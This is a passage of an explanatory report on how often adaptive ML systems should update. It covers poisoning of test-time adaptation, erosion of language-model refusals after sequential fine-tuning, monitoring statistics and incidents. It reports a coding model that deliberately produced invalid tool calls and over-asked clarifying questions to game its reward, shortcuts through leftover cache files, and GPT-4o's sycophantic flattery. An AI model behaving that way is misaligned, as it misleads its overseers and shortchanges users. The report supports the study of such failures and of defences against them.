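|---|---|---|
| Use the median of the batch instead of the mean | 79% to 96% | 72% to 84% |
| Try to remove marks from images | 79% to 93% | 51% to 66% |
| Average the weights over time | 79% to 96% | About 13%, or 41% after the attacker adjusts |

Skipping images with high entropy didn't help either, because the network was even surer about the hostile images than about ordinary ones.

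Averaging the weights comes closest to testing update speed because an average over many updates changes more slowly than the latest weights. But Nguyen and Nguyen applied it through CoTTA, a 2022 method that also averages predictions over altered copies of each image and randomly restores some original weights. Any of these features could have reduced the attack's success. In Lim and colleagues' long-run tests, CoTTA's accuracy on the easy stream was only 17.5%, about half that of no adaptation, although it helped on some other streams.

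None of these poisoning experiments isolates the effect of update speed. To do so, researchers would have to keep the network, the adaptation method and the hostile images the same, vary only the learning rate or the memory length, and measure both the attack's success and the accuracy on honest images.

Such an experiment would need to vary two speeds separately. Tent's learning rate controls the scales and shifts, but Tent replaces the means and standard deviations with every batch, which is the running example at γ = 1. If honest images have a feature mean of 0 and an attacker supplies half the batch with a mean of 2, the batch mean jumps to 1, while a running average with γ = 0.1 would move only to 0.1. Nguyen and Nguyen designed their attack around these shared statistics, so it would probably still mostly work if only the learning rate for the scales and shifts were lowered. They measured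 victims in the same batch as the attacker, so their results don't show how long the damage lasts after the attacker leaves.

Separating users prevents this direct influence unless the operator later combines their updates. Iftee and colleagues consider a system in which each user's device adapts its own copy of the network and a server averages the changes. They report that an attacker who controls one device and sees only the combined network can spread harmful changes to everyone through the average, substantially reducing accuracy for honest users.

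Training on tasks in sequence can also magnify an attack. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) split 10 image classes into five tasks of two classes each and corrupted the images in one task. The corruption did not affect the other classes when a network trained on all the data together, but when it trained on the tasks in sequence without keeping old images, accuracy fell on both earlier and later tasks.

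The corrupted task made up a fifth of the data throughout joint training, but all of the data for part of sequential training. A limit on each source's share of the whole dataset would not prevent this, so the operator also has to limit each source's share of each update. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a checkpoint before each task and restoring it if a test of the network's internal changes suggests poisoning. The test needs an initial task that the operator knows is clean.

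### When task scores hide a change

The language models in these experiments are updated on labelled examples between periods of use, not after every batch. Most of the updates use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights.

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, adapted three models with about one billion parameters each to classify central-bank statements, then to answer school science questions, then to solve arithmetic problems, using 500 training examples per task. After each task, they measured the model's accuracy on all three tasks and, on a fixed set of prompts, compared its next-word probabilities with the original model's.

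The researchers used KL divergence to measure how far the model's word probabilities drifted from their original values. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. At a value of 3, the words the adapted model produces are typically about 20 times as likely as they were in the original model.

| Model | Average accuracy at the start and after each task | Drift after each task |
|---|---|---|
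| Gemma | 40%, 52%, 44%, 32% | 3.0, 3.7, 8.0 |
| Qwen | 38%, 52%, 61%, 59% | 0.5, 0.4, 3.3 |
| Llama | 43%, 54%, 58%, 49% | 0.5, 0.7, 3.8 |

After the first task, all three models had improved and had almost the same accuracy, but Gemma's drift was already about six times that of the others. By the end, Gemma was less accurate than at the start. An operator looking only at the scores after the first task would have had no reason to treat it differently. The score on the newest task was also misleading, because Gemma's accuracy on the science questions rose slightly as it learned them, while its accuracy on the central-bank statements fell by 24 points.

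Drift is a less reliable warning than this example suggests. Across all 18 adapted checkpoints, higher drift went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68). But the correlation was −0.85 with the tasks in their original order and only −0.29 with the order reversed, which could easily be chance. The checkpoints also come from only three models, so they aren't independent.

Part of the drift may be a change in answer format. The arithmetic training data contained only final answers, so the models may have learned to give a number immediately instead of working through the problem. That would sharply change the first word of an answer, which is what the drift measure compares. It could also explain why all three models became worse at arithmetic after training on it. Paula and colleagues present drift as a signal to monitor and don't propose a threshold for action. They didn't test whether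 the models still refused harmful requests.

### Refusals after repeated updates

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on unrelated material can weaken these refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that two models complied with more harmful requests after training on harmless mathematics, film-review or coding data, and with even more when the data included harmful examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ten harmful examples were enough to degrade the internal patterns behind refusal in a model with eight billion parameters. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that earlier defences dealt with only a single round of training, although damage can build up over several.

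Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) measured this build-up in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on three harmless tasks in turn, using all six possible orders and 5,000 examples per task. The tasks were writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They then sent each model 240 harmful requests and used another model to judge whether the responses complied.

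| Model | Compliance before | Average after three tasks | Range over six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9% to 76.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6% to 52.1% |
| Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8% to 15.4% |

Compliance rose in every order on every model. The models did well on the tasks. Mistral's code score, for example, rose from 9.8 to about 54 out of 100, so an operator who checked only task scores would have approved the update.

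The damage built up unevenly. Training Llama on science questions first raised compliance only to 10.4%, but task orders that ended with science questions finished at 47.7% on average. In one task order, Mistral's compliance fell from 72.9% to 57.9% after the last task. A developer therefore needs to test each update on the model that will receive it, because the effects of separate updates on the original model can't simply be added up.

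Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested ways to preserve refusals by mixing 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 examples. In one version, the model learned to produce the supplied refusals and helpful answers. In another, called distillation, a penalty kept its outputs on the safety examples close to the original model's. They measured how often the models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. The results are averages over three of the orders.

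| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

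Training on the tasks alone made both models refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. Supplied answers almost eliminated compliance with harmful requests but made Mistral refuse two-thirds of the harmless ones. In a smaller test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples in the mix, Mistral refused 11 to 15 points fewer harmless requests and complied with 1 to 6 points more harmful ones.

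Like a reset, distillation limits total change, but only in one part of the model's behaviour. The models learned the three tasks about as well with it as without it, so an operator may be able to update quickly on new tasks while barely changing refusals. Distillation also preserves the original model's faults, and Mistral still complied with almost half the harmful requests.

These results also show that measuring how far a model has drifted isn't enough to tell whether it has become safer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction in each model's internal activity that best separates harmful from harmless requests. In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with supplied answers rotated this direction by similar amounts (the cosine similarity to the original was 0.74 and 0.72), but one of the resulting models complied with about 70% of harmful requests and the other with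 1%.

The experiments cover three updates, while a system might receive hundreds over years of use. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards. The harmful requests were direct, without tricks to get round refusals. Results on Mistral and Llama were similar with different random seeds for one order of updates, so chance is unlikely to explain the main pattern. The experiments did not test how far this pattern applies to larger models, whose developers can repeat safety training before each release.

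None of the runs varies update speed alone. The closest comparison comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, who also split 5,000 coding examples into three consecutive updates. Mistral's compliance rose by 17.5 points after the three updates, compared with 7.1 points after a single update on the same number of examples. Llama's rose by 22.9 points after three updates and 24.6 after one. Dividing the same amount of data into more updates may therefore have done extra damage to Mistral but not to Llama. Each condition was run only once and the training schedules may have differed, so these results justify a controlled experiment but don't establish how often to update.

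## Measurements and incidents from deployed systems

Operators of advertising and recommendation systems have made some of the comparisons that laboratory studies lack. Their users supply new labels all day by clicking or not clicking, so an operator can compare older and newer weights for the same model on the same test data.

### Click prediction at intervals of days, hours and minutes

An ad system predicts how likely a user is to click on each ad and uses the predictions to choose which to show. In *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), Xinran He and colleagues measured how quickly such a model goes out of date. They trained on one day of data and tested on each of the next six days. Training daily instead of weekly lowered normalised entropy by about 1%. Normalised entropy is the model's average loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average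 click rate, so lower is better.

In one deployed ad-click model, rebuilding the decision trees could take more than a day on one processor core, while a linear layer on top of them could learn from each click almost immediately. Fast learning made the labels less reliable, because the system labels an ad as ignored if no click arrives within a set time, and a short wait mislabels ads that are clicked later.

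Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) tested shorter intervals at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, in *Monolith*. They trained a click model on five days of public ad data and simulated the next two days, copying new weights to the serving model at different intervals. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one, which would be 50% if the model guessed.

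| Interval between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 |

Updating every five hours gave about two-thirds of the gain from updating every 30 minutes. Halving the interval from an hour to 30 minutes added only 0.02 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but these figures suggest that the benefit of shortening it soon becomes very small.

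In a live test on a ByteDance ads model, continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. This was far more than the largest gain in the simulation, which was about 0.5% of the baseline. The paper doesn't give the age of the batch model, so we can't tell from the live test which update interval produced the improvement.

ByteDance updated some weights more often than others. Most of the model consists of embeddings, lists of numbers that describe individual users or items. An embedding changes only when its user or item appears in the data, so the system can send only the recently changed ones to the serving model every minute. Liu and colleagues estimate that 100,000 changed embeddings take up about 400 megabytes, compared with several terabytes for a whole model. The weights that all users share change more slowly, and the system sends them once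 a day.

The benefit of updating more than once an hour varies between datasets. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) compared updating every ten minutes with not updating during a one-hour test. On three datasets, AUC was between 0.19% and 2.24% lower without updates. The extra engineering would bring little benefit on data like the dataset with the smallest loss, but might bring a great deal on data like the one with the largest.

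### Old weights and old inputs

A recommender can also go out of date because its record of each user is old. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the age of the model's weights. Their model ranks ads in a system that handles about 100,000 requests a second on its largest advertising surface. They kept the weights fixed, continued to refresh the user histories, and tested the model on single days increasingly far from its last training data.

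The model's advantage over the production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day its weights aged, even though it received new inputs. Its advantage in the main test was 0.81%, so at that rate it would disappear after about 16 days, but Ploshkin and colleagues measured gaps of only zero to four days. They now update the weights daily, using the latest three days of prediction targets. Data preparation, training and deployment still leave the model one to two days behind. The researchers expect more frequent updates to help further but haven't tested this.

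*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) compares the effects of outdated user summaries and outdated model weights at Yandex, the Russian search company. The model stores a summary of each user's past behaviour. Using five-day-old summaries reduced the model's improvement over the existing ranker by 0.38 points, while using six-month-old weights reduced it by 3.40 points. The paper concludes that regular retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries.

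The two ages are too different to support that conclusion. The loss was about 0.076 points per day of age for old summaries and about 0.019 points for old weights. Neither loss necessarily grows at a constant rate, so a fair comparison would test both at the same age. The result does show that this system performs substantially worse after six months without retraining. For scale, the configuration that Yandex put into production improved on the existing ranker by 11.7 points.

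### A fraud detector that got worse

New data can also make a model worse. *Patching the Blind Spots* (2026) tested updates to a fraud detector on an industrial dataset. It measured precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of fraud the detector catches.

Even a carefully tuned update, with a single extra round of training, lowered the detector's recall by 7.69% at the same precision and its precision by 2.85% at the same recall. A less careful update lowered precision by 34.80% at the same recall, and retraining from scratch lowered it by 41.73%. Leaving the detector unchanged and adding removable rules written by a language model raised recall by 2.26% and precision by 1.60%.

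They had a reason to show that ordinary updates fail, since they were proposing an alternative. But they also report that on a second dataset, which had no gap between its populations, their rules didn't outperform further training. This suggests that the failure came from a mismatch between the new training examples and the cases the detector later had to classify. Updating more often from the same mismatched data would probably repeat the mistake.

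Few results like this are public. Companies have little reason to report that an update schedule made their product worse, so the published measurements probably overstate how often faster updating helps.

### When retraining repays its cost

Retraining uses computing time and staff time, and it may introduce new faults. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a simple rule for when to accept these costs:

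retrain when P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

An operator should retrain a model when the expected loss that retraining would prevent exceeds the cost of retraining, including its risks. If retraining costs $2,000 and an outdated model would lose $40,000, the operator should retrain once the probability that the pattern in the data has really changed exceeds 5%. If retraining would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 10%.

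The rule explains why one schedule can't suit every system, but it depends on a probability that is hard to estimate. It also assumes the new data is genuine. If false reports might explain the apparent shift, the operator has to add the expected damage from training on them to the cost of retraining.

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured the computing time of ten forecasting methods on daily sales of products in Walmart stores and weekly sales from online retailers. Retraining every month instead of every week often cut computing time by about 75%, and training only once cut it by about 90%. Retraining neural networks less often saved much less time on the daily data, where their computing time levelled off at about half.

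Most methods lost little accuracy even without retraining, with errors in single-number forecasts rising by less than 5%. On the weekly data, less frequent retraining sometimes improved the forecasts. Forecasts of a range of possible sales benefited from more frequent updates. On the daily data, the best interval between updates averaged about two weeks for range forecasts and three to four weeks for single-number forecasts. On the weekly data, it averaged about four weeks for range forecasts and eight to ten weeks for single-number forecasts.

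Retraining less often saves little money relative to the size of the business. For a retailer with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimates that the computing bill for daily data would fall from about $750,000 to $250,000 if the retailer never retrained. That saves $500,000, or 0.05 cents for each of the billion combinations of product and store. If poorer forecasts cost more than that in wasted or missing stock, retraining pays for itself. Zanotti doesn't estimate the cost of forecast errors, and he assumes stable demand, which is when an old model does best.

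In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated what happens when demand for retraining exceeds the budget. Each stream of data changed halfway through, and the operator could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. Dasari compared three ways to decide when to retrain: on a fixed schedule, when the recent error rate passed a threshold, or when a statistical test detected a change in the errors. He also tested a model that learned from every example and never retrained in full. The table gives average accuracy after the change.

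| Policy | Synthetic data | Network intrusions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |
| Retrain on a schedule | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Retrain above an error threshold | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Retrain when a test detects drift | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Learn from every example | 77.4% | 96.0% | 71.5% |

The fixed schedule beat both triggers, an error threshold and a statistical test, on average. The error threshold often reacted to noise and used between 66% and 77% of its budget before the real change. The statistical test often missed gradual drift. When the pattern alternated between two states, the triggers did slightly better than the schedule on synthetic data, but the difference could be due to chance.

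Slow deployment can also leave part of a retraining budget unused without anyone noticing. In one setting, 20 retrainings were planned over 10,000 examples, or one every 500. Training and deployment took 520 examples, and the system couldn't start a new retraining until the last had finished, so it skipped every other one and completed about ten.

Dasari concludes that learning from every example matters more than the choice of retraining policy. The advantage was large on two datasets but only about one point on the loan data. The simulation gave the model each correct label immediately, but a real lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. It used a linear model and no hostile data, so it measured the benefits of fast updating but not the main risks.

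Card fraud data that Dasari rejected for the main experiment shows another problem with triggers. The distributions of 190 of the 428 input features had changed, but accuracy didn't consistently fall. The statistical test still used its entire budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. An operator who retrained whenever the inputs changed could spend a lot of money without improving the detector.

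### Cursor's five-hour cycle

People's reactions are harder to turn into a training signal for a coding assistant, which writes its own outputs, than for an ad model, which learns from clicks on a fixed list of options. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the code-editor company Cursor does this for its coding model, Composer. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of training that makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward and less likely if they earn a low one.

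Cursor can release a new checkpoint about every five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens (pieces of words or code).
2. Software converts these responses into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Engineers run the new checkpoint through a set of coding tests to look for serious regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and begins again.

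Most coding models train on simulated tasks rather than real use. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than its user, so training on real use avoids errors in simulating users.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that the model being trained is the one that produced the data. Suppose an earlier checkpoint often deleted comments from users' code, and an update has corrected this. Training on more feedback about that checkpoint would keep correcting a habit the model no longer has, and could make it avoid removing even comments that are wrong. Late feedback causes the same overshoot in simpler systems. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that older data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

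Cursor also describes the training objective as noisy, so it needs large batches to make progress. A user may delete good code because the project has changed, or keep bad code without reading it. Averaging over more users reduces this noise. For example, if users keep 70% of edits, detecting a rise to 71.6% with a standard error of 0.4 points takes about 26,000 edits from each version. A company with few users would take longer to collect that many, and its data would be older by the time it trained. Cursor has enough traffic to get both large batches and fresh data.

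Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

Cursor reported these figures itself, without margins of error, the number of users or the length of the test. They suggest that training on user feedback improved the model, but they don't show whether the five-hour interval helped, because Cursor didn't compare it with a daily or weekly cycle. The first two measures also resemble the feedback that Cursor trains on. A model can improve on such measures without becoming more useful, as Cursor found when it looked at what its rewards had encouraged.

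### Two ways the rewards failed

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, so these never received a negative reward. As a result, Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which Jackson and colleagues describe as deliberate.

Suppose valid attempts at a hard task succeed 20% of the time, and training gives +1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for a valid attempt is −0.6, so training makes valid attempts less likely. Broken calls that Cursor discards have no effect on training, but they still become more likely as valid attempts become less likely, because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to one. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and giving them a negative reward.

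The other failure was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward kept Composer from asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward so that the editing rate stabilised.

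This behaviour can improve one of the measures in the A/B test. Suppose users keep 90% of edits on 60 easy tasks and 50% on 40 hard ones. If the model edits the code in every task, users keep 74 of 100 edits. If it instead asks a question in half the hard tasks, they keep 64 of 80. The share kept rises from 74% to 80%, although the model has completed less work. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether this affected their results.

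Slower updating would only have delayed both behaviours. Jackson and colleagues argue that live use has an advantage because real users notice when a model avoids the work, so each exploit serves as a bug report. This works only if the reward reflects what users want and someone also monitors behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

Such exploits don't require live users. Cursor's later announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, describes training on 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. It sometimes recovered the missing information from a leftover cache file or by decompiling other code. Cursor found these shortcuts with automated monitoring. The announcement gives no new measurements of real-time training or of different update intervals.

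Cursor expects user feedback to change as its models take on longer tasks. Users now typically respond within an hour, but they might return to a long task only every few hours. There would be less feedback, but it would be clearer because users would be judging a finished result. Cursor is also considering versions for individual organisations. Each version would have fewer users, so each user would have more influence on its training.

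### How far incidents can be trusted

Public incidents have a different bias from company measurements. A chatbot that learns something offensive makes the news within hours, while a slightly outdated model loses a little accuracy every day and rarely attracts attention. Counting headlines would therefore make fast updating look more dangerous than it is. Incidents also lack a comparison group, because nobody ran a second copy of the system with slower updates to see whether it would have failed too.

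Microsoft's Tay is the most famous example, though it may not have involved updating. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and abusive messages. Two days after the release, Microsoft vice president Peter Lee wrote that a coordinated group of users had exploited a vulnerability, but he didn't say what it was.

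Microsoft's chatbot Tay produced many of its worst posts when users told it to repeat their words, which a program can do without learning anything. Tay also wrote offensive replies that nobody had dictated. It might have learned these from users, combined stored phrases, or drawn on text from before its release. Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter as people talked to it, but hasn't published how those conversations affected the system or whether they changed any weights.

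The right remedy depends on how Tay came to produce abuse. If it only repeated what users typed on command, its engineers should have removed the command, and a lower learning rate would have made no difference. If user messages changed its weights, limits on each user's influence and slower updates could have helped. The incident shows that users can quickly make a public chatbot produce abuse, but it isn't reliable evidence about learning rates.

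### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Even a modest change in the weights of two rewards can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a flattering answer scores −2 on the main signal and +3 on user ratings. With 70% of the weight on the main signal and 30% on user ratings, the total is −0.5, and training discourages flattery. With equal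 weights, the total is +0.5, and training encourages it.

Before the launch, expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases was specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

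The A/B test couldn't settle the matter because it measured something close to the faulty reward. If people prefer flattering answers in the moment, a sycophantic model will do well in both training and the test. Jackson and colleagues' argument that real users expose a bad reward fails here, at least until users have had time to notice a pattern or other people criticise it.

OpenAI monitored the release for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to each conversation, which reduced the problem quickly but left the model's weights unchanged. On Monday it began to restore the previous checkpoint, which took about 24 hours and removed what the model had learned in the new release.

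Frequent updates didn't cause GPT-4o's sycophancy. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, a far slower schedule than Cursor's. The April update combined changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they might have caused the sycophancy. It didn't publish tests that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much user ratings contributed.

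A faster schedule could still have made the recovery harder. At one release every five hours, about 14 more checkpoints would have gone out in the three days before the rollback began, and the engineers would have had to work out which were safe to restore.

### A top-rated restaurant that didn't exist

The mass false reports against Gmail's spam filter are a clearer case of people manipulating a system through its inputs than either Tay or GPT-4o. In another clearer case, the journalist Oobah Butler manipulated the ranking of London restaurants on the review site TripAdvisor in 2017 and documented the result. He listed his garden shed as a restaurant and arranged for friends to post invented reviews. The listing started in 18,149th place and reached first place on 1 November, about six months later.

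Averaging over a long history of reviews gives little protection here. A few false reviews barely change the average of a well-known restaurant with thousands of honest ones, but the shed had no honest customers, so Butler's friends supplied all the evidence about its food. Requiring more reviews before a new restaurant could rank highly would have delayed the hoax, but Butler could have asked for more. TripAdvisor needed information from another source, such as proof that someone had eaten there.

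TripAdvisor responded that it checks for other kinds of fraud because real businesses have no reason to invent a restaurant. Its ranking may follow a fixed formula instead of a trained model, but either way the system updated its estimate of each restaurant from data that strangers supplied, as the running example does.

### Models that fell behind in 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic made the problems caused by slow updating unusually visible. In May 2020 *MIT Technology Review* reported that bulk orders had disrupted the automated stock system of a company that supplied sauces and condiments to shops in India. The system had learned from ordinary demand and could no longer predict what to reorder.

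Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, used a model to predict whether a product would be on the shelf when a shopper arrived. *Fortune* reported in June 2020 that, by the company's figures, the model's accuracy had fallen from 93% to 61% as customers began to stockpile. Instacart responded by training on up to ten days of shopping data instead of several weeks.

Five days into the stockpiling, new behaviour would make up half of a ten-day history but only a sixth of a 30-day one. Retraining more often on a 30-day history wouldn't change that share. Zanotti's finding that retailers can safely retrain less often wouldn't apply here, because it depends on demand staying stable.

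The 32-point drop reflects more than slow updating. Empty shelves also made stock harder to predict, so even a model trained on the latest data might have scored well below 93%. To separate the two effects, Instacart would have had to run models with long and short histories side by side. A ten-day memory also has a drawback once shopping returns to normal, because the model then has to relearn ordinary demand from recent data that still includes the stockpiling.

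## Testing and regulation as limits on update speed

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o would have been harder if the company had already released newer versions trained from the faulty one. This difficulty is the main argument for releasing updates no faster than the operator can detect a bad one. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, describes a plausible future in which AI companies keep a constantly learning model in-house and release snapshots about as often as they can test them thoroughly.

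### How long it takes to detect a bad update

Suppose a system handles 90% of cases correctly and an update lowers this to 89%. The operator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (called 80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of cases needed from each version is about

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.11) / 0.01² ≈ 11,600

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false alarm rate in a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% power. The next bracket adds the variances of a single case under the two versions. The denominator is the square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many cases.

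This number and the volume of traffic set a minimum interval between releases. The table assumes that each version handles half the cases and that the operator learns every outcome immediately.

| Change after the update | Cases per version | Time at 1,000 cases a day | Time at 100,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success falls from 90% to 80% | 155 | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| Success falls from 90% to 89% | 11,600 | 23 days | 6 hours |
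| Success falls from 90% to 89.9% | 1.1 million | 6 years | 22 days |
| A serious harm rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 185,000 | 1 year | 4 days |
| A serious harm rises from 1 to 2 in a million | 18.5 million | 102 years | 1 year |

Rare harms take so long to detect because almost no cases involve one. Even with 185,000 cases per version, the operator is comparing about 19 harmful events under one version with 37 under the other. Late outcomes lengthen the wait. If a lender learns only after a year whether a borrower has repaid, it has to add a year to every figure.

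No interval is long enough to detect every possible fault, so the operator has to decide which faults matter. Large faults cause fewer extra failures than small ones because testing detects them sooner. A ten-point fall causes about 15 extra failures before the test ends, a one-point fall about 116, and a fall of a tenth of a point about 1,100.

Tests before release have the same limit. Cursor, for example, produces a checkpoint every five hours and runs each one through a set of coding tests. If such a set had 500 tasks and the usual success rate was 90%, comparing two versions' scores would reliably detect only falls of about five percentage points or more.

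### Small declines that add up

Suppose each release lowers the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, and the operator tests it against the previous release, using 11,600 cases from each. About 8% of releases would fail the test, only slightly more than the 5% that would fail if nothing had changed. After 20 releases, the success rate could be almost two percentage points lower, even though nearly every release passed.

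The remedy is to also compare each new version with a fixed reference version. By the tenth release, the gap from the reference is about one point, which the same test has an 80% chance of detecting. By the twentieth, the test is almost certain to detect the gap.

A fixed reference can also become too easy to beat. If the world changes and the reference now gets only 80% of current cases right, a new version that gets 85% passes the comparison, even though users once had 90%. An operator therefore needs a minimum standard that doesn't depend on how well the reference performs. The operator also needs to replace the test cases from time to time, because engineers who keep choosing the version that scores best on the same cases will gradually fit the system to those cases.

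### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

In shadow running, the new version processes real inputs but its outputs never reach users. Both versions handle the same cases, so the operator can ignore the cases where they agree. Suppose only the old version is right in 2% of cases, and only the new version is right in 1%. Detecting this one-point fall in accuracy takes about 1,850 cases, compared with 11,600 per version if each version were tested on separate cases.

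Shadow running works well for a spam filter, because an email is spam or genuine whatever the filter predicts. It is less useful for a coding assistant, because users never see the new version's edits and so can't keep or delete them. Shadow running also can't show how spammers or customers will react to the new version.

A staged release shows the new version to a small share of users first, then to more if the results are good. With 5% of traffic on the new version and 95% on the old one, the operator needs about 6,300 cases from the new version, because the old one supplies plenty of data for comparison. At 100,000 cases a day this takes about 30 hours, compared with 6 hours for an even split. If the new version is bad, it reaches about half as many cases as it would under an even split, but the test takes five times as long.

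Rollback then restores an earlier checkpoint. If detection takes 30 hours and a new release goes out every five hours, six more releases may follow the faulty one before the alarm, so the operator has to keep at least that many old checkpoints. Restoring the weights does not remove the data that the faulty version generated, so in a closed loop the operator has to remove that data before training again, or the fault may return.

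### Tests that permit continuous monitoring

The figure of 11,600 cases assumes that the operator checks the result once, at the end. Most operators watch a live dashboard and want to stop as soon as something looks wrong. If they apply an ordinary two-sided 5% test at ten evenly spaced times and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%.

Sequential tests account for repeated checks of the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) adapted them to deployed models in *Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They use held-out data to calculate an upper limit on the model's original error rate. During deployment, they update a lower limit on the current error rate as labels arrive. An alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. If a change in the inputs doesn't raise the error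 rate, the chance of an alarm stays within the permitted false alarm rate.

One way to calculate such limits is to treat the test as a series of bets. Suppose the original failure rate is known to be 10%. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the current rate is higher:

1. Each failure multiplies the stake by 1.1.
2. Each success multiplies it by about 0.989.
3. The alarm sounds if the stake ever reaches 20.

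If the failure rate is still 10%, the bets are fair, because 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.989 is 1 after rounding. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the operator checks it.

If the failure rate rises to 11%, the alarm sounds after about 5,500 cases on average. A test that checks the data only once needs about 5,700 when the original rate is known, so continuous monitoring adds little delay here, although the time to an alarm varies a lot. Continuous monitoring helps most with large faults. If the failure rate jumps to 20%, the alarm sounds after about 300 cases.

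The size of the bet affects which faults the operator can detect and how quickly. If each failure doubled the stake and each success cut it by 11%, a 20% failure rate would trigger the alarm after only about 70 cases. But at an 11% failure rate the stake would usually shrink, and the operator would probably never detect the fault. Dividing the stake among several bet sizes lets the operator detect both kinds of fault, with a small delay for each.

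Frequent releases complicate the method. Over 10,000 cases at the normal failure rate, the stake typically shrinks to about 0.5% of its starting value. If the failure rate then rises to 11%, the alarm takes about 15,000 cases to trigger. The operator can start a new bet with each release, but if each bet has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 releases may produce one false alarm on average.

Monitoring also depends on truthful outcome reports. An attacker can trigger the rollback of a good update by adding enough false failure reports to raise the failure rate by one point, or hide a bad update by reporting false successes.

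### Proposals for language models that keep learning

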